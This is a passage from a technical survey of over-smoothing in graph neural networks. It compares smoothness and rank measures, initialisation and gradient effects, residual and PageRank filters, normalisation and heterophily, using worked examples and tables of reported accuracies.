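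They conclude that the definition is too strict because it excludes the state that a GCN approaches. The axioms involve only the feature matrix, but the smooth subspace of a GCN depends on the degrees of the graph's nodes. They consider a measure valid only for networks whose propagation matrix is compatible with it.

If a GCN's features align with its smooth subspace and keep a non-zero size, the unnormalised energy stays above zero on any connected graph with unequal degrees. So if the energy of aligned features reaches zero on such a graph, the features themselves must have vanished. Bison and Sperduti call this over-shrinking and use the point to criticise earlier work by Arroyo and colleagues on vanishing gradients.

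The same applies to the survey by Rusch and colleagues. They passed 128 random features per node through a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE (a network that combines each node's own features with an average of its neighbours') on Cora and two other graphs. The unnormalised energy reached zero to machine precision within 64 layers in all three networks. For the GCN, this is a sign of norm collapse. Averaging alone could not have brought the energy to zero so fast, because 64 averaging steps on Cora leave 79% of the slowest component.

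### Fifty steps without weights

To show over-smoothing without shrinking the features, Bison and Sperduti removed the weights and nonlinearities and multiplied the features 50 times by D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), the averaging matrix without self-loops. They used two graphs from ENZYMES, a collection of protein structure graphs.

One graph had 37 nodes with an average of 4.54 neighbours each and a degree variance of 0.98. The overall size of its features settled at about 10, while the energy computed with L fell faster than the unnormalised energy. The other was a complete graph of four nodes, each with degree 3. Both energies collapsed to rounding error in fewer than 20 steps, and their ratio stayed at 3, the common degree, for about 13 steps. This speed matches the spectrum, where the only factor besides 1 is −1/3, so each step divides the energy by nine.

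The third test used the largest connected component of Cora. A random linear layer first reduced the number of features, and the same repeated averaging followed. Again, the energy computed with L fell quickly while the size of the features settled at a non-zero value.

That fall does not mean the features had reached the smooth subspace. Cora's slowest-decaying component has a frequency of about 0.0036 with self-loops, and at most twice that without them, so it keeps at least about 70% of its size over 50 steps. It adds little to the energy because each squared component is multiplied by its frequency. Most of the early drop comes from rough components, which averaging removes first.

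### Distances and higher-order energies

Oono and Suzuki's distance to the smooth subspace gives every fading component the same weight. For networks whose limit is constant, Wu and colleagues use the corresponding measure, the distance between X and the matrix in which every row is the mean row of X. On the path, the GCN's limit (0.80, 0.98, 0.98, 0.80) is at distance 0 from the GCN's smooth subspace but 0.18 from the constant signals.

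Guan and Shi place the distance and the Dirichlet energy in one family. Let c_i be, as before, the row with the amounts of the eigenvector u_i in each column of X. Up to a factor 1/n, their energy of order m is

the sum over positive frequencies of λ̃_i^m ‖c_i‖².

The order-0 energy is the squared distance to the smooth subspace, and the order-1 energy is the Dirichlet energy. The order-2 energy, called the Laplacian energy, is the squared size of the change that one more averaging step would make. Higher orders give more weight to frequencies above 1 and less to those below 1. An averaging step that turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 1.63, 0, 0) leaves 27% of the order-0 energy, 14% of the order-1 energy and 7% of the order-2 energy.

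Guan and Shi prove that all these energies are equivalent up to constant factors on a given connected graph, so if one decays exponentially with depth, the others do too. This is because raising the order by one multiplies each term by a number between the smallest positive frequency and the largest. But the constants can be far from 1. A feature column of length 1 that consists only of the component with Cora's smallest positive frequency has an order-0 energy of 1, an order-1 energy of 0.0036 and an order-2 energy of 0.000013. A high-order energy can therefore be small even when the features lie entirely outside the smooth subspace.

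They also measured the Laplacian energy of GCNs and GATs on Cora at initialisation, and at 256 layers it was below 10^(−14). Averaging with S̃ alone would still leave 40% of the slowest component at that depth, so the weights and the ReLU must account for most of the drop. Norm collapse is the most likely explanation, since the measure does not divide by the size of the features.

### Numerical and effective rank

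A network can lose accuracy with depth even when its energy stays steady. Rusch and colleagues trained GCNs of 1 to 128 layers on Cora and found that adding a bias, the same learned vector at every node, kept the energy roughly constant at all depths, but accuracy fell as badly as without the bias. This may be because the rows of S̃ do not all sum to one, so averaging turns a uniform bias into differences between nodes that depend only on the graph. The energy then stays positive even if nothing of the input is left.

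Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, propose to measure rank instead. The exact rank is no use, because it can stay high at every finite depth. They therefore use two continuous substitutes, which they compute from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the feature matrix:

- The numerical rank is (the sum of σ_k²) / σ₁².
- The effective rank is exp(−the sum of p_k ln p_k), where p_k is σ_k divided by the sum of all singular values.

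Both equal r if the matrix has r non-zero singular values, all equal, and both approach 1 as one singular value comes to dominate the others. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero number does not change either of them.

The path shows how they behave. Give each node its own feature, so that X is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, and average with S̃:

| Steps | Energy with L̃ | Energy divided by ‖X‖² | Numerical rank | Effective rank |
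|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.583 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.144 | 1.61 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 1.29 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 1.006 | 1.30 |

The exact rank is 4 in every row. The numerical rank drops faster than the effective rank because it squares the singular values, which makes small ones count for less.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate GCNs and GATs with 2 to 24 layers and correlated each measure with accuracy. Drops in rank closely matched the loss of accuracy, even where the energies did not change. They also followed untrained networks for up to 300 layers, and proved that the numerical rank tends to one for a broad family of architectures. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Are we measuring oversmoothing in graph neural networks correctly?*, they argue that energies are informative only in very deep networks, whereas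 typical networks lose accuracy with as few as 10 layers.

The correlation makes rank a better warning sign than the energies, but it does not establish that low rank causes the loss. A deep network that fails to train for some other reason stays close to its random initial weights, which already give features of nearly rank one. Low rank is also not harmful by itself. If every column of X is a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1) on the path, the rank is one, but the two halves are perfectly separable. On Cora, which has seven classes, features that took one distinct value per class would separate the classes with a rank of at most seven.

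### Matching the measure to the network

Roth (2024), in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing*, compared two energies with the rank-one distance, a rank measure that takes less computation, on 14 kinds of network. The rank-one distance scales X to length 1 and subtracts a rank-one matrix built from the longest row and the longest column of X, each scaled to length 1. The networks had random weights, a ReLU after each layer and 96 layers, and Roth ran them on the karate club graph with 50 random seeds.

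The unnormalised energy went to zero only for GAT, GraphSAGE and the graph transformer UniMP, which all take weighted means. The energy with L went to zero for the GCN, a GCN with residual connections and one version of GCNII, which mixes the input back in at every layer. The rank-one distance went to zero for all six. It also went to zero for two networks where neither energy did: GGCN, which allows negative edge weights, and a version of GIN, which sums over neighbours and then applies a small neural network.

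Kormann and colleagues follow the same logic, with a degree-normalised energy for GCNs and either the unnormalised energy or the distance to the mean for attention networks and GraphSAGE. On a connected graph that is not bipartite, the choices are:

| Propagation matrix | Value at node i in the limit | Measure that reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| S̃, the standard GCN | proportional to √(d_i + 1) | Energy with L̃, or distance to the smooth subspace |
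| D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), without self-loops | proportional to √d_i | Energy with L |
| Plain or weighted mean, including attention | the same for all nodes | Unnormalised energy, or distance to the mean |
| Others, such as those with negative weights | depends on the matrix | Rank-one distance; numerical or effective rank tends to 1 |

The energies and distances in this table also need dividing by the size of the features. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) gives an example in which the features of two neighbouring nodes shrink from 10 and 12 to 1 and 1.2. Their energy falls from 4 to 0.04, but their difference relative to their size stays the same. Dividing the energy by ‖X‖² gives 0.016 both times. This ratio is the Rayleigh quotient, the weighted mean of the frequencies in the features.

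Weights can distort the unscaled energy in either direction. If each layer also multiplies the features by 0.5 in the example with the identity matrix on the path, the energy after eight layers is 0.000000026, which looks like extreme over-smoothing. If each layer multiplies them by 2 instead, the energy rises from 2.33 to 112, which looks like the opposite. The Rayleigh quotient is 0.0017 in both cases.

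*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that transform features along each edge before comparing them. Like Zhang and colleagues, it divides the energy by the squared norm. It measures this ratio after the last propagation layer and before the classifier, so the classifier's design does not affect the result. However, it uses the unnormalised energy for every type of network it compares. For a GCN that has converged on an irregular graph, such a ratio would still level off above zero. On the path, it would level off at 0.02 if each edge is counted once and the factor 1/n is left out.

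Dividing by the norm breaks the triangle inequality, one of the axioms of Rusch and colleagues. On two linked nodes, the signal (11, 9) has a Rayleigh quotient of about 0.02 and (−10, −10) has 0, but their sum, (1, −1), has 2. A small quotient in a trained network also does not show that its nodes have become indistinguishable. A classifier with an intercept can subtract 10 from (11, 9) and tell the two nodes apart as easily as it could with (1, −1).

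## Whether over-smoothing explains why deep networks fail

The usual explanation of why deep graph networks fail is that averaging is a low-pass filter, and repeating it removes the information that separates the classes. Since deep GCNs do lose accuracy, people conclude that smoothing must be the cause. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning*, a paper from October 2026, still argues that repeated aggregation dilutes what is specific to each node, which makes the network less able to discriminate.

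The premises hold within limits. S̃ is close to a low-pass filter, and infinitely many steps do reduce a node's features to little more than its connected component and its degree. At finite depth, the loss of information depends on the graph, and on Cora the slowest-decaying component of the signal takes about 192 steps to halve. Accuracy also falls with depth. When Kormann and colleagues went from 2 layers to 64 in tuned GCNs, it dropped from 75.5% to 18.1% on Citeseer and from 87.7% to 40.5% on Pubmed.

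It still doesn't follow that over-smoothing explains why deep GCNs fail. Besides averaging more often, a deeper GCN has more weight matrices and ReLUs, its gradients pass through more layers, and each prediction draws on a larger neighbourhood. Any of these could lower accuracy.

### Switching off the parts of a layer

Park and colleagues removed parts of 128-layer GCNs and GATs and tracked three measures of how much the nodes differ, on ten datasets. The differences decayed fast only in the versions that had both weights and ReLU, including the one that never used the graph. Removing only ReLU slowed the decay a great deal.

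In the complete networks, nearly all feature values were zero after the first few layers. Park and colleagues call this norm collapse "zero-collapsing", and it also happens in ordinary neural networks.

Much of the shrinkage in the features comes from the size of the random starting weights. Park and colleagues used Glorot initialisation, which gives the weights variance 1/d in a layer with d inputs and d outputs. This keeps the average squared size of the features constant only if no ReLU follows. ReLU removes half of the squared size on average, so each layer multiplies the size of the features by about 1/√2, or 0.71. The features keep 6% of their original size after 8 layers, 0.4% after 16 and about 5 × 10^(−20) of it after 128. Averaging, by comparison, leaves 97% of Cora's slowest-decaying component after 8 steps.

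He initialisation doubles the weight variance to 2/d to make up for ReLU. When Park and colleagues switched to it, the differences between nodes decayed much more slowly. They point out that PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph networks, uses Glorot weights by default although most of its users choose ReLU, and that many papers on over-smoothing also combine Glorot weights with ReLU.

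This is good evidence that the steep exponential curves in earlier papers were mostly norm collapse, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the networks were untrained. Park and colleagues say that a plain 128-layer network cannot be trained at all. Their three measures also do not divide by the size of the features, so rapid shrinkage hides any effect of averaging on the nodes' relative positions. Epping and colleagues calculate that averaging makes the nodes of a wide random ReLU network more alike, relative to the size of their features, at the same rate whatever the size of the weights. He initialisation would then restore the size of the features but not the differences that averaging removes.

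Trained networks can behave quite differently. In the tuned GCNs of Kormann and colleagues, the Dirichlet energy did not decay exponentially with depth, but MAD, which depends only on the angles between feature vectors, fell somewhat. They interpret this as the vectors growing longer while pointing in more similar directions, which would be smoothing without norm collapse.

### Shrinking gradients

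Small features would do no harm if later weights could scale them back up, but the network has to learn those weights from a signal that shrinks as well. Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, worked out how much of this signal one layer passes on. For a layer without a nonlinearity, they looked at the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its singular values are all the products

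|1 − λ̃_i| × (a singular value of W).

Backpropagation through a GCN layer scales the gradient's component at frequency λ̃_i by |1 − λ̃_i|, the same factor by which the forward pass scales the features, and the weights then stretch or shrink it further. Since this factor is never above 1, a GCN layer passes on gradients no better than an ordinary layer with the same weights.

Vanishing gradients and averaging thus partly overlap as explanations. Averaging is one cause of the vanishing at high frequencies, but it hardly affects Cora's slowest-decaying component at moderate depth, where the weights and ReLU dominate. A layer's gradient is the product of the features from the layers below and the error from the layers above, so with Glorot weights and ReLU it is multiplied by about 0.71 for every layer in the network, regardless of the layer's own position. With 64 layers, the gradients are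 less than a billionth of the size they would be with He weights.

Arroyo and colleagues also prove that if every layer is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor, then all features go to zero, and so does the Dirichlet energy. They concluded that over-smoothing arises this way in practice, not through a projection onto the smooth subspace. Bison and Sperduti object that this collapse to zero is over-shrinking. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Arroyo and colleagues link vanishing gradients to "feature collapse", where they had earlier written over-smoothing.

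Their energy measurements used untrained networks with random input features. For accuracy they tested a layer of the form

H_next = ΛH + B F(H),

where F is an ordinary graph layer and Λ and B are fixed matrices. With the eigenvalues of Λ close to 1, each layer carries its input forward almost unchanged, and accuracy on Cora did not fall with depth. The same idea helped on a benchmark in which the network predicts the function of a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, from its atoms and bonds. There, a version that also aggregated over several hops reached an average precision of 69.0%, against 61.4% without the special choice of Λ and 60.9% for a plain GCN. The term ΛH is a form of residual connection, though, so it also changes which frequencies the layer lets through. The improvement can't tell us which of the two effects was responsible.

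### Smoothing of the error signal

Smoothing can damage training even when the gradients do not vanish for the reasons above. Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, asks why training does not reach weights large enough to counteract smoothing, even though a deep network with such weights would have a lower loss.

The error signal at the output is roughly each node's prediction error, and it passes backwards through the transpose of the averaging matrix once per layer. Suppose the nodes of the four-node path have the target values (1, 1, −1, −1) and their features have become identical by the last layer. The network can then only predict the same number for every node. The best such number is 0, which leaves the errors (−1, −1, 1, 1). If we ignore the weights, eight layers of the random-walk average shrink this signal to about (−0.09, −0.06, 0.06, 0.09). An error of 1 at every node would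 instead settle at (0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8), which still sums to 4.

As the error passes backward through the layers, the part shared by all nodes remains and the part that differs between nodes fades. But the last layer alone can remove the shared part by fitting the best constant. The earlier layers then have almost no error left from which to learn to tell the nodes apart.

Keriven proves this for deep graph networks with smooth nonlinearities whose weights do not enlarge the features too much. Once the last layer reaches a stationary point, where its gradient is close to zero, the gradients of all other layers are close to zero too. In regression with targets that average to zero, some of these points have a loss of about half the variance of the targets, the same as predicting 0 everywhere. This differs from the classical vanishing-gradient problem. Keriven constructs graph networks of any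 depth that satisfy the conditions for backward smoothing and still have a gradient of size 1 in every layer. Keriven also constructs ordinary networks of any depth whose last layer is trained while some other layer's gradient stays at 1.

The theorem gives smoothing a causal role that Park and colleagues deny it, but it concerns very deep networks. With weights that do not expand the features, the required depth is about

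2 ln(1/δ) / ln(1/λ),

up to an unspecified constant, where δ is the size to which the gradients must fall and λ is the slowest factor of the averaging. For δ = 0.01 and Cora's factor of 0.9964, this is about 2,500 layers. For the version of Cora with random edges added, it is about 90. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, and Keriven did see training stall in a 100-layer network on a graph of Wikipedia articles. But the theorem cannot account for a GCN that fails on Cora at eight layers. It also excludes ReLU, residual connections and normalisation.

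### Does smoothing alone remove the class information?

Over-smoothing, if it goes far enough, does explain why deep networks fail, and an experiment by Park and colleagues demonstrates this clearly. They gave every node the features of the first node, so that all nodes started out identical, and trained GCNs, GATs and ordinary networks on five datasets. The GCNs reached at least 91.3% of their accuracy with the real features, and exceeded that accuracy on Chameleon. Park and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, that a GCN can escape from over-smoothing.

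In a GCN, however, over-smoothed features are proportional to √(d_i + 1), not identical across nodes. On the path, one averaging step turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.91, 1.07, 1.07, 0.91), so the nodes differ by degree, and further layers spread this information about the graph's structure. The GCNs must have classified nodes from the pattern of links around them. If the test had started from over-smoothed features, they would have stayed in the smooth subspace in a GCN without biases or batch normalisation, because averaging, weights and ReLU all keep features there.

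Identical features are the over-smoothed state for a GAT, and the GATs failed in this test, as did the networks that ignore the graph. The features had their normal size, so complete smoothing is enough to make nodes indistinguishable, even without shrinking their features to zero.

To see how close real networks come to complete mixing, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026), in *Aggregation Dispersion*, measure the mixing from the graph alone. They start a random walker at each node and let it stay put half of the time. The aggregation dispersion is the mean squared distance, over all pairs of nodes, between the walkers' probability distributions after k steps. It is zero exactly when every node averages over the same mixture of nodes, which makes the averaged features identical across nodes whatever the input.

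They then trained seven kinds of network, each with two nonlinearities, at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers on 11 datasets. Across depths, the logarithm of the dispersion had a mean absolute correlation of 0.721 with test accuracy, slightly above the 0.688 for effective rank, which requires trained networks. The dispersion's correlation with accuracy is weaker support for the smoothing explanation than it looks, because the dispersion never rises with depth, and almost anything that falls steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy. In a regression that already lets accuracy change with depth at a different rate for each dataset, adding the dispersion raises the explained share of the variance by only 0.8 percentage points. The dispersion scored 0.602 at detecting networks that had lost accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while depth alone scored 0.780.

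A comparison at fixed depth is more telling. Ed-dib and Aboussalah varied the propagation matrix while keeping the graph and number of layers the same, and found a mean absolute correlation of 0.763 between dispersion and accuracy, which depth cannot explain. But because the average uses absolute values, it would also count any cases where more mixing went with higher accuracy.

Arnaiz-Rodríguez and Errica, in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, argue that whether a network's features still separate the classes matters more than how smooth they are. For instance, doubling the weights of a trained ReLU network without biases changes the Dirichlet energy of its features but none of its predictions. And if all nodes of one class collapse to one point and all nodes of another class to a different point, a measure of smoothness indicates a collapse even though the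 classifier is perfect. They also cite a 2021 paper by Cong and colleagues, who found over-smoothing only in networks with frozen weights.

One of Arnaiz-Rodríguez and Errica's own experiments is less convincing. When they repeated Roth and Liebig's doubling of the weights on Cora, the energy of a GCN divided by the squared size of its features stayed flat with both the original and the doubled weights. They take this to mean that the features were only rescaled and not necessarily over-smoothed. But their formula uses the unnormalised Laplacian, so the ratio would also level off above zero in an over-smoothed GCN, and the flat curve is consistent with both readings.

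### Deep networks that do work

If vanishing gradients are the problem, the standard remedies for them should also work on graphs. Park and colleagues trained GCNs on eight datasets, with up to 1,024 layers on six of them and limits of 64 and 512 layers on the two largest. They used no dropout or weight decay, and compared plain GCNs with ones that had residual connections, batch normalisation or both. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature column to a standard mean and variance. Each technique reduced the loss of accuracy, and with both, accuracy stayed stable as depth increased.

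Batch normalisation and residual connections help deep networks, but this does not identify why the networks fail, because both would also help a network that suffered only from over-smoothing. Batch normalisation undoes the shrinkage, but it also subtracts each column's mean, which removes much of the smooth component. Residual connections carry the gradient back, and they also carry unsmoothed features forward.

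Kormann and colleagues compared remedies that differ more. PairNorm, a normalisation step, holds the total distance between the nodes' features constant. GCNII, besides mixing the input back in, keeps the weight matrices close to the identity. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | GCN, 2 layers | GCN, 64 layers | GCN with PairNorm, 64 layers | GCNII, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 76.3 |
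| Citeseer | 75.5 | 18.1 | 21.9 | 77.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.7 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 88.6 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 25.9 | 65.0 | 85.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 58.0 |

PairNorm recovered most of the lost accuracy on Pubmed and much of it on Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, but very little on Cora and Citeseer. Keeping the node representations apart is therefore not enough, because the distances PairNorm preserves may be unrelated to the classes.

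GCNII avoids the failure on all five, but depth adds little on the three citation networks and Photo, where 64 layers did at best about two points better than a two-layer GCN. Kormann and colleagues suspect that the information relevant to a node's class lies within a few edges of it, so a larger neighbourhood adds mostly irrelevant material. Such benchmarks are useful for detecting when a deep network is broken, but not for learning what a working one is good for. Park and colleagues found their best results at greater depth on Squirrel, Chameleon and a large citation network, and Arroyo and colleagues used forty layers for the peptides.

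### How much of the loss each explanation covers

On Cora, a plain GCN loses 45 points of accuracy between 2 and 64 layers. Averaging alone can explain little of this loss, because the model by Liu and colleagues, which averages with S̃ but does not add weights as it gets deeper, stayed accurate up to about 75 steps. The same result rules out neighbourhood size as the main cause on Cora, since that model draws on the same nodes as a GCN of equal depth. The remaining possible causes are the weights, the ReLUs and the difficulty of training them. At 64 layers, the shrinkage from Glorot weights would be enough to stop learning.

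The failure at eight layers, which accounts for 41 of the 45 points lost, is harder to explain. Features at 6% of their original size are not hopelessly small, and Keriven's theorem doesn't apply at that depth. Both effects may be needed, with the averaging removing most of the high-frequency signal in both directions while the weights and ReLU weaken the rest. Kormann and colleagues found that the angles between nodes on Cora narrowed at the depth where accuracy fell, but the angles are also narrow in a network that has failed to train. Training plain GCNs from He weights and recording their accuracy could separate the two effects, but Park and colleagues report only node similarity and feature sizes for that initialisation.

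Smoothing could account for more of the loss on dense graphs. Products in Photo have 31 neighbours on average, compared with 4 for papers in Cora. Between two layers and four, where the weights still cause little shrinkage, a GCN loses 12 points of accuracy on Photo and GCNII loses almost nothing. However, accuracy on Photo dropped before the angles between nodes did, and if a collapse of the features had caused the loss, the angles should have dropped first.

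Roman-Empire also had this order, and the spectrum suggests why. Linked words mostly belong to different classes, so the class signal has a high frequency and a low-pass filter weakens it from the first layer on. A GCN falls from 41.5% with two layers to 27.3% with four, while GCNII rises from 56.9% to 65.1%. Kormann and colleagues attribute such losses to uninformative neighbourhoods rather than over-smoothing. But when a neighbourhood's average hides the class, low-pass filtering is doing harm, long before the features become alike.

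## Filters that keep more than the lowest frequencies

On Roman-Empire, GCNII kept its accuracy at 64 layers, while the plain GCN lost most of its accuracy. GCNII mixes the input back in at every layer, which changes the frequency response. Most other remedies for over-smoothing also change the frequency response, and one can compare them by how much of the signal they keep at each frequency after many layers.

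### Three kinds of residual connection

With a plain residual connection, and without weights or ReLU, a layer computes (I + S̃)X, which has the response 2 − λ̃. After K layers, the smooth component has grown by 2^K. Relative to it, the component at frequency λ̃ has shrunk by

(1 − λ̃/2)^K.

With a plain residual connection, low frequencies decay at half the usual rate, so on Cora the slowest component takes about 384 layers to halve instead of 192. Expanding (I + S̃)^K gives a sum of the powers S̃^k with binomial weights, most of which lie near k = K/2, so 64 residual layers average about as much as 32 plain steps. The raw features then have only one part in 2^64 of the total weight. The residual connection therefore delays over-smoothing but leads to the same limit.

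Personalised PageRank has a different limit. Its name comes from Google's method of ranking web pages, and it describes a random walker who jumps back to the starting node with probability α at every step. In APPNP, which Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann introduced in 2019, a small neural network first transforms each node's features into H, and the model then repeats

Z_next = (1 − α) S̃Z + αH.

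Take one component, with amount h in H. At the fixed point its amount z satisfies z = (1 − α)(1 − λ̃)z + αh, so the response is

α / (α + (1 − α)λ̃).

The response is 1 at frequency 0 and α at frequency 1, and it can never fall below α/(2 − α), its value at frequency 2. With α = 0.1, that floor is about 5%. On the four-node path, the amounts left relative to the smooth component are:

| Frequency λ̃ | S̃, 8 steps | Plain residual, 8 layers | Plain residual, 64 layers | PageRank limit, α = 0.1 |
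|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.271 | 8% | 31% | 0.009% | 29% |
| 0.833 | 0.00006% | 1.3% | almost 0 | 12% |
| 1.229 | 0.0008% | 0.05% | almost 0 | 8% |

The floor on the filter's response is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many iterations. After one iteration, the response is α + (1 − α)(1 − λ̃), which is zero at λ̃ ≈ 1.11 when α = 0.1.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the PageRank response by α gives 1/(1 + γλ̃) with γ = 1/α − 1, which is Shuman and colleagues' denoising filter. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same link to denoising for several networks. APPNP minimises the distance between Z and H plus γ times the Dirichlet energy of Z. SGC's averaging reduces the energy without any term that keeps Z close to the input, so it can lose the input's information.

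Zhu and colleagues also designed a network with a "high-pass" version of the fitting term, called GNN-HF. From their closed form, its response is

(1 + βλ̃) / (1 + (β + γ)λ̃),

where β ≥ 0 is a setting. This still falls as frequency rises, so GNN-HF is a low-pass filter with a higher floor. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, it keeps 18% at frequency 1, where PageRank keeps 10%.

GCNII uses the same return to the input, but each layer also multiplies the features by a weight matrix close to the identity. If that matrix is exactly the identity, the linear response is PageRank's. If it multiplies some direction of the features by m, the fixed point becomes

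αm / (1 − m(1 − α)(1 − λ̃)),

which is again non-zero at every frequency. But the fixed point exists at frequency 0 only if m(1 − α) is below 1. With α = 0.1, a weight matrix that stretches a direction by more than 1.11 at every layer makes the smooth component grow without limit, and the floor then becomes negligible beside it.

This condition affects how one reads the theorem in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that, in linear networks with initial residuals and random weights, the features' distance from any one-dimensional subspace stays above a positive constant with high probability. This distance is not normalised by the size of the features, so it can stay positive while the features align. *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*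 (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalised measure and finds that residual connections mitigate over-smoothing for some families of random weights and prevent it for others.

Scholkemper and colleagues also show that, with suitable weights, such a network can produce exactly the matrices whose columns are linear combinations of the input columns multiplied by powers of the propagation matrix. The initial residual therefore lets the network apply any polynomial filter, whereas a deep linear GCN without it can use only what remains of the input after multiplication by S̃^K.

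### The floor also lets noise through

In the block model with two classes, PageRank protects the class signal. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between the class means settles at

(p + q) / (p + ((2 − α)/α) q)

times its original size. This is just the PageRank response at the class signal's frequency, 2q/(p + q). For the worked example with p = 0.03, q = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the gap stays at 18% of its original size however long the propagation runs. Eight plain averaging steps would leave 0.4%.

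PageRank limits how much noise can be removed. It is a weighted sum of averages over 0, 1, 2, … steps with weights α(1 − α)^k. (Wu, Chen and colleagues print the series without its factor α.) A node's own noise therefore has a weight of at least α, here 0.1, so its standard deviation cannot fall below 0.1 of the original. The z-score is at most 0.18/0.1 = 1.8 times that of the raw features, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68%. On the same graph, two plain averaging steps reach 93%, but six reach only 57%. APPNP's accuracy in this example peaks at about 79%, after a single iteration.

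Noise has equal strength at all frequencies, and in a dense graph nearly all frequencies are close to 1, the middle of the spectrum. PageRank keeps a fraction of about α of each component there, including the noise. Any other filter that keeps the middle of the spectrum also keeps the noise there.

In simulations with α = 0.1, Wu, Chen and colleagues found that APPNP performed better than plain averaging at large depths on every graph they tried. But plain averaging had a higher best accuracy on larger graphs and on graphs with stronger communities. They conclude that an initial residual makes it safe to add layers but does not guarantee a better model.

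### Centring and rescaling

BatchNorm and PairNorm both centre the columns of the feature matrix and then rescale them. BatchNorm divides each column by its own length, while basic PairNorm multiplies the whole matrix by a single number.

For the random-walk average, centring removes the dominant mode completely, because that mode is a constant column. For S̃, centring removes only part of it. On the path, centring the smooth eigenvector (0.447, 0.548, 0.548, 0.447) leaves (−0.05, 0.05, 0.05, −0.05). Rescaling then stretches this remainder to (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which depends only on the nodes' degrees.

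Rescaling is more useful for the slow components, which it enlarges again once centring has removed most of the smooth part. Scholkemper and colleagues prove that the features of a linear network with BatchNorm and k feature columns converge, for any weights, to the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the centred propagation matrix. Components outside this space still fade, so in the limit the network keeps only the part of the input that lies in those k directions.

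BatchNorm scales each column separately, which matters because random weights sometimes nearly cancel the dominant component in one column. BatchNorm then enlarges that column, including its other components, while PairNorm leaves it small relative to the other columns. Scholkemper and colleagues passed Cora through untrained 256-layer GCNs and found that, without ReLU, the version with PairNorm collapsed to rank one. The versions with BatchNorm kept a rank above two. With ReLU, the PairNorm version did not collapse either, which their theory does not explain.

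One of their theorems guarantees that with BatchNorm the features stay away from any direction that overlaps the constant signal. This follows immediately from centring, which makes the columns perpendicular to the constant signal. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it rules out a return to the old smooth direction, but the features could still collapse onto a new one, as they did with PairNorm.

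Scholkemper and colleagues also trained GCNs with five-fold cross-validation on Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network of computer science papers. The mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

| GCN | Cora | Citeseer | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned depth, no normalisation | 82.6 | 89.4 | 67.4 |
| 20 layers, no normalisation | 46.0 | 65.6 | 6.0 |
| 20 layers, PairNorm | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
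| 20 layers, BatchNorm | 84.0 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| 20 layers, GraphNormv2 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

GraphNormv2, the paper's own method, learns how much of each leading eigenvector to subtract and improves on BatchNorm by about one point. Normalisation keeps the 20-layer networks from failing completely, but on ogbn-arxiv they remain ten points behind a network of tuned depth without normalisation.

### When the classes differ across edges

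All of these filters favour low frequencies. But in a strongly heterophilous graph with two classes, nearly all edges join different classes, so the class signal lies near the top of the spectrum.

Chanpuriya and Musco (2022) analysed this case in *Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily*. In the two-class block model, each averaging step without self-loops multiplies the class signal by r = (p − q)/(p + q), which is negative when p is below q. After K steps the factor is r^K. If r is close to −1, almost the whole gap between the class means survives. An odd K swaps the two means, but this doesn't affect a classifier trained on the averaged features. The class signal nearly disappears when r is close to 0, because each node's neighbours are then split almost evenly between the classes, so their average is nearly the same for every node.

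Self-loops upset this symmetry. If a node has d neighbours, adding itself to the average changes the factor from r to

(1 + dr) / (1 + d).

For d = 10:

| Edges within classes | Factor without self-loops | Factor with self-loops | Left after 8 steps without | Left after 8 steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.909 | 43% | 47% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.091 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 45% | −0.1 | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
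| 5% | −0.9 | −0.727 | 43% | 8% |

A self-loop adds a little of the node's own class signal to every average. This reinforces the neighbours' signal under homophily and opposes it under heterophily. In the worst case, r = −1/d, the node's contribution exactly cancels its neighbours' and one averaging step erases the class signal.

Chanpuriya and Musco simulated graphs with 1,000 nodes, an average degree of 10 and two averaging steps. At r = −0.9, SGC, which uses self-loops, pushed the two classes' values together. The formula predicts that SGC would keep 53% of the gap at r = −0.9 and 83% at r = 0.9.

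Strong heterophily survives averaging partly because there are only two classes. With c classes of equal size, the factor without self-loops becomes (p − q)/(p + (c − 1)q). Even if no edge joins two nodes of the same class, this is only −1/(c − 1). For five classes it is −0.25, because a node's neighbours are spread over four other classes and their features largely cancel out. Heterophily survives averaging better if each class links mainly to its own particular partner classes.

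### Filters that learn their response

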